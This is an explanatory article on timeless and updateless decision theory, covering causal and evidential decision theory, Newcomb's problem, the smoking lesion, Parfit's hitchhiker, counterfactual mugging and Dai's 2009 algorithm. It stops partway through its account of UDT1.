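# Updateless and timeless decision theory: choosing a whole strategy or choosing one action at a time

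## What do decision theories disagree about, and what is a strategy?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), and Wei Dai, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT). Both theories appeared in 2009 and 2010 and grew out of dissatisfaction with two older ones, causal and evidential decision theory. They keep most of the older approach, including probabilities and a measure of how good each outcome is, and under both, the agent should still do what is best on average. They differ from the older theories over which facts an agent should treat as varying with its choice. UDT also differs over whether the agent should choose a single action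 or a whole plan.

### Actions, observations and strategies

Suppose someone about to go for a walk hears a weather forecast. The forecast is the *observation*. The two available *actions* are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. *Utility* is a number that represents how much the walker values an outcome, say 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 6 for walking with an umbrella in any weather, and 0 for getting soaked. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

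Before the forecast, the walker thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. That 50 per cent is the *prior*, the probability an agent holds before taking a given observation into account. Suppose the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather. On hearing "rain", the walker raises the probability of rain from 50 to 80 per cent. This step is called *updating*. An agent that updates conditions its probabilities on what it has observed, and only then compares its options. The umbrella is now worth 6 and going without is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the walker takes it. After a dry forecast, the umbrella is still worth 6 but going without is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the walker leaves it behind.

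A *strategy* is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. Many authors say "policy" instead, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, uses the programmer's term "input-output mapping". Two observations and two actions make four strategies, and the walker can score all four before hearing any forecast:

| Strategy | After a "rain" forecast | After a "dry" forecast | Expected utility from the prior |
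|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | take umbrella | take umbrella | 6 |
| Follow the forecast | take umbrella | leave it | 7 |
| Defy the forecast | leave it | take umbrella | 4 |
| Never carry | leave it | leave it | 5 |

The walker who updates and then picks an action ends up following the forecast, which is also the best of the four strategies. The two methods are guaranteed to match in a case like this because a strategy's score is 0.5 times the value of its action after "rain" plus 0.5 times the value of its action after "dry". Each term depends only on the action for one observation, so choosing the best action after each observation also maximizes the total score.

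In most situations, it makes no difference whether an agent picks a strategy or makes a *local choice*, choosing an action only for the observation at hand. Local choice also takes far less computation, since with two actions and twenty possible observations there are 1,048,576 strategies to compare. The difference matters when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. Someone who can predict the agent's behaviour can create this dependence, which is why predictors appear so often in this literature.

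### What an act causes and what it indicates

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both tell an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities belong in the calculation. Write a for an action, x for an outcome, U(x) for its utility and e for everything the agent has observed so far. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability:

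EU(a) = Σ P(x | a, e) · U(x)

CDT puts a counterfactual in the place of the condition:

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ x | e) · U(x)

The sums run over all possible outcomes, and "a □→ x" means "if the agent were to do a, x would come about". In each sum, the probabilities depend on the option being considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that CDT takes that dependence "to be causal rather than merely evidential".

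Under EDT, an act raises the probability of an outcome whenever it is evidence for that outcome, for whatever reason, while under CDT it does so only if it would help cause the outcome. A CDT agent gives anything its act cannot affect, such as the past, the same probabilities for every act it considers.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates the difference between correlation and causation with an invented medical story. One study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who do not. A second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a particular gene. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of abstainers die of abscesses. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. (The two studies are not quite consistent, since no mixture of 89 and 8 averages 90, but the pattern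 is clear.) Gum slightly protects both groups, but it looks deadly because the gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum.

CDT recommends chewing, because chewing lowers the risk whether or not one has the gene. EDT, on the usual reading, recommends abstaining, because chewing is evidence that one has the gene. Most people agree with CDT here. Philosophers call cases with this structure Solomon's problem, after a version about the biblical king, and they are the standard objection to EDT. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent following it would chew, since it could notice its own craving and would then learn nothing more about its genes from chewing. Yudkowsky remarks that proponents of this "tickle defence" believe it also changes EDT's answer in the case where that answer looks best.

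### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised that case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being called the Predictor, which has an excellent record of forecasting human choices, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The player may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B beforehand if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to take both. By the time the player chooses, the Predictor has gone, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

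Let the Predictor be right 99 per cent of the time about each kind of player, and let utility equal dollars. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT takes one box by a wide margin. With these prizes, it would still favour one box if the Predictor's accuracy were anything above 50.05 per cent.

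A CDT agent starts from some probability p that box B is already full. Its choice cannot affect p, so p stays the same in both lines:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. Another argument reaches the same conclusion without using probabilities. If box B is full, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and taking only box B gives $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives $1,000 and taking only box B gives nothing. An option that does better in every state of the world *dominates* the other, and causal theorists hold that one should take the dominant option whenever one's act has no influence on the state. Yudkowsky adds a friend who can see into box B from behind. Whatever the friend sees, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only box B.

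People who take one box leave with about a million dollars, while those who take two usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists accept this but do not think it refutes their theory. They argue, in a reply that goes back to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, that the Predictor pays people for being irrational, so it is unsurprising that irrational people end up richer.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, makes a less familiar complaint about the causal calculation, which is that it yields bad forecasts. Suppose a CDT agent knows it is the two-boxing sort and so sets p, the probability that the opaque box holds $1 million, at 0.01. By its own formula, taking one box is worth $10,000, but the average player who takes one box gets $990,000. The agent is therefore comparing its options using a figure that no one who takes one box should expect to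 receive. A causal theorist can answer that the formula is meant to measure what the act contributes, not to forecast the payoff. That answer is coherent, but whether it is satisfying depends on what one wants an expected utility to measure.

### Ranking options before and after

A CDT agent's preferred choice in Newcomb's problem also depends on when it chooses. Suppose the agent learns of the game a day early, before the Predictor has made its forecast, and can irrevocably commit itself to a choice. Committing to one box would now, with 99 per cent probability, *cause* the Predictor to fill box B. CDT therefore recommends making the commitment, although it would recommend taking both boxes if the agent waited until the next day to choose. The commitment has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for staying free, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. Once in front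 of the boxes, however, the agent would prefer to break the commitment and take both.

People often want to restrict their future choices because their preferences change over time. Ulysses has himself bound to the mast because he knows that he will rank the options differently once he hears the Sirens. In an example from Yudkowsky, the change comes from learning a single fact. At noon somebody rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if the number is above 34. Otherwise, the payment depends on a switch. Setting Y pays $2,400 for certain, and setting X gives a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, X amounts to a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and Y to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and many people prefer X. Once they learn that the die came up 34 or lower, many of the same people prefer the certain $2,400. Such a person will pay a penny in the morning to move the switch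 to X and another penny after noon to move it back to Y.

An agent that maximises expected utility avoids that trap, because the 66 losing numbers pay the same on both settings and so don't affect the comparison. CDT's difficulty in Newcomb's problem must therefore have another source. EDT has a corresponding difficulty, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives them an unconscious urge for chocolate ice cream and the other an urge for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that causes the chocolate urge later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who ate each flavour, 90 per cent had drunk the matching soda.

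At the ice-cream counter, an EDT agent values chocolate at 900,000 and vanilla at 101,000, so it eats chocolate. If it is asked to commit before drinking anything, it values them at 500,000 and 501,000 and commits to vanilla. Its tastes are the same both times, but its choice at the counter is evidence of which soda it drank, while a commitment made before drinking is not evidence of which soda it will get.

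Philosophers call a decision rule free of such conflicts *dynamically consistent*. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, states the condition in terms of plans, requiring that a plan be rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. Philosophers dispute whether CDT violates this condition in Newcomb's problem. Its defenders point out that the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every moment. The agent wants to make the early promise because it influences the Predictor, much as a government may sign a treaty to influence another government rather than to guard against its own future weakness. On this view, the early and late choices are different acts with different effects, so the agent's preferences do not reverse.

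Yudkowsky replies that if people who resolve early to take one box end up as rich as people who decide on the spot to take one box, the timing makes no difference to anything the agent cares about, and a rule that pays for an early decision wastes money. He concedes that this is close to the point in dispute, because a causal theorist will insist that the early decider *brought about* the million while the late decider merely received it. The argument is stronger as a demand to treat CDT and EDT alike. If CDT's behaviour can be excused because the causal relations have changed in the meantime, EDT's behaviour with the sodas can be excused because the news value has changed, and few causal theorists would want to grant that.

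Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a more general defence in 2004. They argued that if a rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. TDT and UDT start from the same position as Meacham, and were designed to make the promise unnecessary. Yudkowsky extended this demand from the timing of choices to the whole decision procedure. He called the extended demand reflective consistency, meaning that an agent able to rewrite the way it decides should see no gain in doing so.

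### How the two theories appeared

The main steps took about a year. On 19 March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle on LessWrong called counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must decide whether to pay after a coin toss it has already lost. On 13 August, Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because he didn't expect Yudkowsky's theory to appear soon. The post describes a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as one string and returns its decision as another, without explicit updating. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, and this version is now called UDT1. On 19 August, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in response to a question from Dai.

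In February 2010, Dai revised his proposal from UDT1 to UDT1.1. According to Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the agent in UDT1.1 searches over whole mappings from observations to actions, whereas in UDT1 it searched over single actions. A passage that Rice quotes traces the idea of deciding by selecting a policy to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994. Yudkowsky's full-length paper on TDT also came out in 2010.

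## How does timeless decision theory choose an action?

TDT is closely related to CDT. Under both theories, an agent uses a causal model to compare its options by considering how things would go if it chose differently. A CDT agent supposes a different physical act, such as a hand reaching for one box instead of two, while a TDT agent supposes a different result for the computation that moves the hand, and therefore a different result wherever else somebody runs or simulates that computation. Yudkowsky's reason for including a computation's result in a causal model comes from a puzzle about calculators rather than from a decision problem.

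### Two calculators and a missing node

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics of these graphs. In a properly drawn graph, two variables that do not affect each other can correlate only through a shared cause. The correlation disappears for anyone who already knows that cause, which is then said to *screen off* each variable from the other. Suppose somebody photocopies a letter and sends one copy to Mars and one to Venus. You can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars envelope, unless you already read the letter before it was copied.

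*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replaces the envelopes with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to compute 123 × 456. You have inspected both machines completely but have not done the multiplication. If you learn that the Mars display reads 56,088, you will expect the same on Venus. The displays are therefore not independent for you, although they should be, since you know everything about the calculators' shared origin.

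Yudkowsky's 2010 paper illustrates the mistake with two sound calculators that both compute 678 × 987. You have been reliably told that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each 50 per cent. If you treated the two displays as independent, you would have to give 25 per cent to each of the four combinations, which means a 50 per cent chance that the calculators disagree. But Yudkowsky says you would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if one particular mismatch appears.

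*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about the result of a computation whose definition you fully know, such as the product of two given numbers. Suppose three calculators multiply the same two numbers, and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086. Yudkowsky gives the product its own node in the graph, with an arrow to each display, so that it acts like an unobserved common cause. You would infer from the displays that the product is probably 56,088, and then conclude that the third calculator has a fault, such as a bad transistor. The graph describes the knowledge of someone with limited computing power, and Yudkowsky does not claim that the product exists somewhere and physically affects the displays. A person who saw every logical consequence of their beliefs at once would not need the extra node.

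### The procedure and its formula

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, and it can turn up in several places, just as the product does. TDT therefore treats it in the same way:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, with a node for the unknown result of the agent's own decision computation. Arrows run from it to the agent's act, to the act of any copy, and to the forecast of anyone who works out what the agent will do.
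2. Condition on what the agent knows, including the starting state of the computation: its code, its goals and the observations it has received.
3. For each available action, set the node to that action. Cut the arrows that lead into the node, leave everything upstream as it was, and recompute everything downstream.
4. Calculate the expected utility under each setting, and output the action that scores highest.

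In the notation used above for CDT and EDT, Yudkowsky's 2009 formula is:

argmax over a of Σ P(this computation yields a □→ x | rest of universe) · U(x)

Here a, x and U(x) are again an action, an outcome and its utility, and "argmax" picks the action for which the sum is largest. P is the agent's probability distribution, represented as a causal graph. "This computation yields a" is the event that the formula returns a. The sign □→ still means "if this were so, that would come about", but the agent now calculates what would come about by directly setting the node for the computation's output to a and following the arrows that lead out of it. The terms to the right of the bar are what the agent takes as given.

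Yudkowsky lets the formula refer to its own result through what he calls a Gödelian diagonal, a standard construction by which a program can contain a description of itself. This may seem circular, but step 3 prevents an endless regress because the agent assumes an output inside the calculation instead of computing it there.

Cutting the upstream arrows also prevents a mistake that Gary Drescher, the author of *Good and Real*, described in a comment under the 2009 post. Suppose an agent's options include action 6, worth 6, and action 7, worth 7. The agent evaluates action 7 correctly, then considers action 6 and reasons, "If I choose 6, then 6 must be worth at least 7, because I always choose the best option and I know of one worth 7." The conclusion follows from the agent's premises but is false. A TDT agent doesn't reason this way, because when it sets its output to 6 it infers nothing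 about what would have led it to choose 6.

### Newcomb's problem and a copy of oneself

The 2010 paper describes a mechanism for Newcomb's Predictor. At 7 a.m. the Predictor copies Andy, a person who runs on a computer, and puts the copy through the whole experiment. It fills box B if the copy takes only that box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who knew Andy's exact state at 7 a.m., but could not work out what he would do, would still expect the two Andys to make the same choice. The graph therefore needs a node for the result of Andy's deliberation, with arrows to the copy's choice and the original's, for the same reason as in the calculator argument.

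If Andy follows TDT, he sets that node to "one box" and works out that the copy would take one box, box B would be full, and he would get $1,000,000. Setting it to "both boxes" would give him $1,000, so he takes one box, as an EDT agent would. A CDT agent intervenes only on the act at 8 a.m., which leaves the copy's choice unchanged, and takes both boxes. When the Predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's node to the prediction and attaches the error rate to that arrow, which gives the same figures as EDT.

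Yudkowsky objects that a CDT agent compares its options by considering a world in which two runs of the same computation give different answers, even though the agent can see that such a world is impossible. A TDT agent also considers impossible worlds, because its computation has only one actual output, but it doesn't know which worlds are impossible until it has finished deciding.

Many readers will still object that nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can alter the box. Martin Gardner sharpened this objection in 1974 by making the prize depend on whether a large number, already written on a slip of paper in the box, is prime. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change whether a number is prime. He adds that nobody can change their own decision either, if "change" means that it first has one value and then another. In his view, a decision *determines* outcomes without changing them, and it can determine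 a past prediction in the same sense that it determines a future payment. A causal theorist will accept the point about change but deny that a chooser should care about determining outcomes in this thin sense.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy leaves the Predictor out altogether. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two identical deterministic agents who each know that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperating:

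- Cooperate: 2p
- Defect: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting gives an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the probability p that the other agent cooperates, so two CDT agents both defect and get 1 each. In a TDT agent's graph, a single node determines both agents' acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives each agent 2, while setting it to "defect" gives each agent 1, so both agents cooperate. EDT also leads to cooperation, because each agent's own act is conclusive evidence about the other's.

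Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an imperfect copy, such as an opponent who will take the same action as you 90 per cent of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating then has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2, and cooperating remains better as long as the chance of a match is above 75 per cent. They also accept that if a programmer can rewrite one of the agents after the copying and before the game, CDT correctly recommends making it defect. TDT gives no reason to reject this recommendation, since the rewritten agent no longer runs the same computation as its opponent.

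### The smoking lesion

TDT has agreed with EDT so far, but in the smoking lesion it agrees with CDT. This is the chewing-gum case with harmless cigarettes instead of gum, where a gene causes both the taste for cigarettes and cancer. As before, an EDT agent abstains on the usual reading, while a CDT agent that enjoys cigarettes smokes.

The gene lies upstream of a TDT agent's decision. It helped to form the desires with which the computation starts, and no arrow runs from the output back to it. When the agent sets its output to "smoke" or to "abstain", the probability of the gene stays the same, so it smokes. The chewing-gum figures given earlier show the arithmetic. Let g be the agent's probability that it carries the gene:

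- Risk of death if it chews: 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) = 0.08 + 0.81g
- Risk of death if it abstains: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) = 0.11 + 0.88g

Chewing carries the lower risk for every value of g.

A TDT agent learns something about its genes before it compares the options. In step 2 it conditions on its own goals, and if those include a craving for cigarettes, it already knows that it is more likely to carry the gene. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) contrasts this with a CDT agent that assigns itself the average person's chance of carrying the gene, and so chooses the right act based on a wrong forecast. The contrast seems overstated, because CDT's formula also conditions on everything the agent has observed, which can include a craving.

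A commenter under that post proposed a harder case, in which everybody wants to smoke and the gene only makes the desire stronger. An agent might then know exactly how much it wants a cigarette without knowing whether that desire is unusually strong. This is a problem for the tickle defence of EDT, which requires the agent to learn all it can from its desires before it acts. The case makes the estimate of g vague but doesn't change TDT's recommendation, which depends on the direction of the causal arrows.

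A remaining worry is that other people share a TDT agent's decision, and that they might be the gene carriers. Yudkowsky addresses this in his 2010 paper for the chewing-gum case, after explaining how the correlation between chewing and the gene could persist. If everyone had read the study and reasoned well causally, everyone would chew, and chewing would indicate nothing. So he imagines that non-carriers reason evidentially and abstain, while carriers follow some other procedure and chew. In his graph, the gene determines which procedure a person runs but doesn't affect what either procedure outputs. If the carriers' procedure output "abstain" instead, all the carriers would abstain. They would have the same genes and more abscesses, and abstaining would no longer indicate good health.

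### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case that is harder for TDT, because the agent chooses after learning how things turned out. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who predicts people very well will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they arrive. Nobody can force him to pay, he is entirely selfish, and paying or refusing has no further consequences. He is now safe in the city and must decide whether to pay.

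Let survival be worth 1,000,000 and the money 100. A CDT agent in the city reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Refusing is worth 1,000,000 and paying 999,900, so it refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it has been rescued and paying would be no further evidence of that. A driver who can predict these refusals leaves either agent in the desert.

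Yudkowsky holds that a TDT agent pays. The driver decides whether to stop by predicting what the traveller's computation would output in the city, so her decision is downstream of the node. In step 3 the agent recomputes everything downstream, which Yudkowsky takes to include facts the agent already knows. If the traveller sets his output to "refuse", the driver does not stop in the recomputed outcome and he dies, so refusing is worth 0, while paying is worth 999,900. He does not need to have promised or resolved to pay beforehand. He would pay even if he had not known that anyone was predicting him, as long as he now has good reason to believe that someone was.

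Whether the traveller pays depends on how he treats his observation that he is alive. In the formula, "rest of universe" stands to the right of the bar, where an agent normally puts what it has observed. If he treats his survival as settled, as the walker in the earlier example treats a forecast of rain, both options include a rescue and refusing comes out 100 ahead. To pay, he has to know that he is safe and still evaluate refusal as if it meant dying in the desert. This isn't a contradiction, because a counterfactual may depart from known facts. But it means that a TDT agent accepts an observation at one step and overrides it at the next, and a skeptic can fairly ask why it should.

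In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai raised a related case in which two similar but not identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move before choosing. In ordinary probabilistic reasoning, the second player's choice gives it no information about a move it has already seen. Dai asked whether the correlation between the two choices also disappears in TDT. If it does, the second player will defect, and a first player who foresees this will defect too, leaving both worse off than if they had cooperated. The rescued traveller is in the same position as the second player.

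TDT updates at step 2, and the update has two effects. First, it changes the probabilities of everything that is not downstream of the agent's output, and step 3 never reverses those changes. If the traveller sees a coin land heads, and the coin is unrelated to his decision, it is heads in every option he compares. Second, the update fixes which computation the node represents. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, which may take many inputs, from a computation, which is an algorithm with its inputs filled in. For example, "multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and 678 × 987 is a computation. The traveller in the city runs his decision algorithm on the input "I have been rescued and the driver wants $100", and the node represents the output for that input alone.

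TDT is a theory of local choice. The agent chooses an action only for what it has actually observed, and decides how to respond to other observations only when it makes them. A commenter under the same post described TDT as a choice of actions in each given state of knowledge. Choosing one action is enough for the hitchhiker because the driver cares only about what the hitchhiker would do in the city.

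### Does the graph assume the answer?

Drescher's main objection was that TDT assumes the conclusion it is supposed to justify. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the simulation in Newcomb's problem would have done if the agent had taken both boxes. One-boxers think it would have taken both too, while two-boxers think it might have done something else, even though its choice in fact matches the agent's. A graph in which a single node controls both the agent and the simulation assumes the one-boxers' answer. Drescher thought the objection would matter more when the agent and the simulation were only roughly alike, because then nobody could argue that they were the same program.

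Yudkowsky answered by applying the calculator example to the Predictor. Suppose you have read your own source code and the Predictor's, but you still don't know what you will decide. You expect the Predictor's forecast to match your choice, although neither causes the other and you have inspected every physical cause they share. Under the rules for causal graphs, the match must have an unobserved common cause, and the only remaining candidate is the result of your decision computation. He invited readers to propose another graph that fits the same facts.

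That is a good argument for including the node, but it does not quite settle which node an agent should intervene on. A causal theorist can draw the same graph, use it to forecast what Andy and the box will do, and calculate the value of an option by altering only the physical act. Yudkowsky concedes in the 2010 paper that using these diagrams does not commit anyone to his decision procedure. His main argument for the procedure itself, apart from the money, is that a TDT agent can test its predictions. If it takes both boxes once out of curiosity, it finds box B empty, as it had calculated. A CDT agent that expects an empty box and takes only box B for a change finds a million dollars in it. The causal theorist replies that the proper test is for some outside force, unknown to the Predictor, to press the one-box button for the agent, and in that test box B is empty. Each side has chosen the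 experiment that matches its own reading of "if I chose differently", so Drescher's objection still largely stands.

Drescher's alternative, metacircular decision theory, was meant to derive the right conditional. An agent that considers a hypothetical action has to ignore some of what it knows, or it will make the mistake about actions 6 and 7. Drescher observed that decision theories differ in which facts they ignore. An agent follows CDT if it keeps the laws of nature and every fact about the past and present except those about its own decision-making. If it also keeps the facts about the future, it is a fatalist, for whom choice is futile. Drescher proposed that the agent should choose which facts to ignore. It picks the set that leads to the best outcome when it evaluates its ordinary options, provided the winning option does not conflict with anything it knows. It repeats this process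 until its choice stops changing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does best by keeping the fact that its program is equivalent to the simulation and ignoring facts about what the two of them choose, so it takes one box.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* objects that the phrase "leads to the best outcome" already presupposes a decision theory. Suppose a CDT agent starts revising its way of reasoning at 7 a.m., judging each option by what adopting it would cause. Reasoning like a TDT agent will cause good results with any predictor who examines the agent after 7 a.m., so the agent adopts it for those cases. The change can't affect what earlier predictors saw, so the agent keeps using CDT with them. It then sees no reason to revise further, and it continues to take both boxes whenever the Predictor examined it at 6:59 a.m. An agent that started from another theory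 might settle on a different way of reasoning. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had described a test for decision theories but had not yet supplied a decision theory.

Drescher largely agreed. He called his proposal "too simpleminded to be correct" and said TDT looked more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. His one reservation concerned a single prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. The two would decide in the same way only if that way of deciding were described abstractly enough to leave out whose points each of them wants. Drescher did not want to identify himself with that abstraction. He preferred to start from the particular person and arrive at "if I cooperate, so will he" as a conclusion.

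### What TDT does not specify about the graph

Whether Drescher could arrive at it depends on how similar the two men's reasoning is, and TDT has no general rule for measuring that. Two programs that provably give the same result share a node, even if one takes a shortcut. For example, Gauss's shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 shares a node with adding them one by one, because both give 5,050. For a predictor who is merely reliable, the 2010 paper draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, for reasons Yudkowsky admits are "somewhat ad-hoc". He suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for relations between mathematical facts, because the first link in a chain of proofs settles all the others, while knowing the first link in a chain of causes leaves the last one uncertain.

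According to the 2009 post, TDT also lacks a method for drawing a graph in which some computations depend on others, correlate with them to an uncertain degree, or reason about them in general terms without simulating them. TDT doesn't explain where the probabilities of mathematical statements come from either. According to the 2010 paper, "ask a human mathematician" is an adequate answer for now. A commenter objected that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a famous conjecture like P = NP, let alone how to measure the correlation between two different minds. Yudkowsky answered that he had no formal theory of logical uncertainty and had only added a few simple inferences to causal graphs.

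Dai showed that the gap can affect what agents do. Three TDT agents, A, B and C, play a prisoner's dilemma in which each is equally likely to face either of the others. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. The agents differ only in their beliefs about how alike they are. A and B believe they are perfectly correlated with each other, and all three believe C is correlated with neither. C therefore defects. A and B expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate, and C gets 6 from facing either of them. Because C does choose differently from the others, the outcome confirms all their beliefs, though a different set of beliefs would have led all three to cooperate. Yudkowsky doubted that agents who reasoned well would form such beliefs, but said that he had no general solution and was working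 through the cases by hand.

The 2010 paper also postpones the formal statement of the algorithm, because Yudkowsky wanted to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a decision should still look best once the agent knows it has chosen it. The paper never returns to those steps. Yudkowsky defends the gaps by arguing that CDT is no better off, since its textbooks take the counterfactual probabilities for granted, and that the description of a philosophical puzzle normally gives its causal structure. This defence is fair for Newcomb's problem and for exact copies. But an agent that had to draw its own graph would need a general account of what would happen if it acted differently, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory account yet existed.

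## What changes when the agent does not update on what it sees?

A TDT agent still updates on facts that don't depend on its decision, such as the result of an ordinary coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a game in which agents that update this way do worse on average than agents that don't. In Dai's updateless theory, the agent handles the game by not conditioning on what it has seen.

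### Counterfactual mugging

Omega is a being that never lies and predicts people's choices very reliably, including choices they never actually face. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 had the coin landed heads. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for the $100. One day Omega turns up, explains these rules, tells you that the coin has landed heads, and asks for the money. (The sides of the coin follow Dai's version. Nesov had them the other way round.)

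Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for being someone who refuses. After the toss, you can no longer get the $10,000, and paying costs you $100. Nesov also ruled out the ordinary reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, and paying affects nothing else. You had not heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have committed yourself to paying by, say, signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused.

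A commenter under the post gave an everyday version. While you are out, a lottery van stops at your house with two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. A friend buys one for you with his own money, it loses, and he asks you for $100. Two readers said they would repay him. Others pointed out that friendship gives you an ordinary causal reason to pay, and that nothing in the story makes his purchase depend on whether you would repay him. Omega's game involves no friendship, and what Omega does depends on whether you would pay.

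CDT, EDT and TDT agents all refuse to pay once they know the coin landed heads. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would have committed in advance if it could do so before Omega gathered the information behind its prediction. Once the coin has landed heads, it reasons that handing over $100 cannot cause anything good. An EDT agent would have agreed to pay before it learned the result, because agreeing would have been evidence that Omega had predicted payment. Once it knows the coin landed heads, it assigns tails zero probability whichever act it considers, so the prediction does not affect its payoff.

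A TDT agent comes closer to paying but still refuses. Omega predicts what the agent's decision computation would return on hearing "heads", so the prediction is downstream of the node that the agent sets. If the coin had landed tails, setting that node to "pay" would have earned the agent $10,000. But the coin, unlike the rescue in Parfit's hitchhiker, is not downstream of the node. It is heads whether or not the agent pays, so paying costs $100 and gains nothing.

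In July 2009, Yudkowsky listed the puzzle among the problems he could not solve, in a version with a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize. He had no doubt that an agent expecting many such offers would rewrite itself to pay, but he lacked a general theory that gave this answer. It seemed to him that he wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know how the coin had landed, and act on that decision even though he did know.

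CDT might be able to justify the updateless choice without ignoring anything the agent sees. To learn what you would do on hearing "heads", Omega might run a simulation of you that hears "heads", and you might be that simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) sets out the argument for Newcomb's problem. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real player or the predictor's simulation expects one-boxing to be worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, because in the simulation its act causes the predictor to fill the box.

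The argument carries over to the mugging. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only after tails. Then exactly one instance of you hears "heads" however the coin lands, and it seems natural to give a 50 per cent chance each to being the simulation and being real. If the simulated you cares about the real one's money, the expected gain from paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. Any credence above about 1 per cent in being the simulation would make paying worthwhile.

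This approach needs a theory of how likely you are to be a simulation, and philosophers disagree about that. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin and then either simulates the player once or fills the box at random. On one view, the player should think there is a 1 in 4 chance of being the simulation, and on another, 1 in 3. Cooper and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about whether it is a simulation can follow the strategy that was best in advance. They also show that no reasonable set of beliefs will always make this possible when small changes in the agent's strategy can cause sudden jumps in what others do.

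### Dai's algorithm of 2009

A UDT1 agent can choose without wondering whether it is a simulation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls the agent's decision program S, its input X and its output Y. He asks what would follow if S returned one output on X instead of another. Any program that runs S on X would receive that output, and so would any program that runs a different procedure S′ that always gives the same answer as S. If a procedure reproduces only the first bit of S's answer, the choice determines that bit. Dai calls all of these effects the *logical consequences* of the choice.

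He then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, so it works with a list of candidates:

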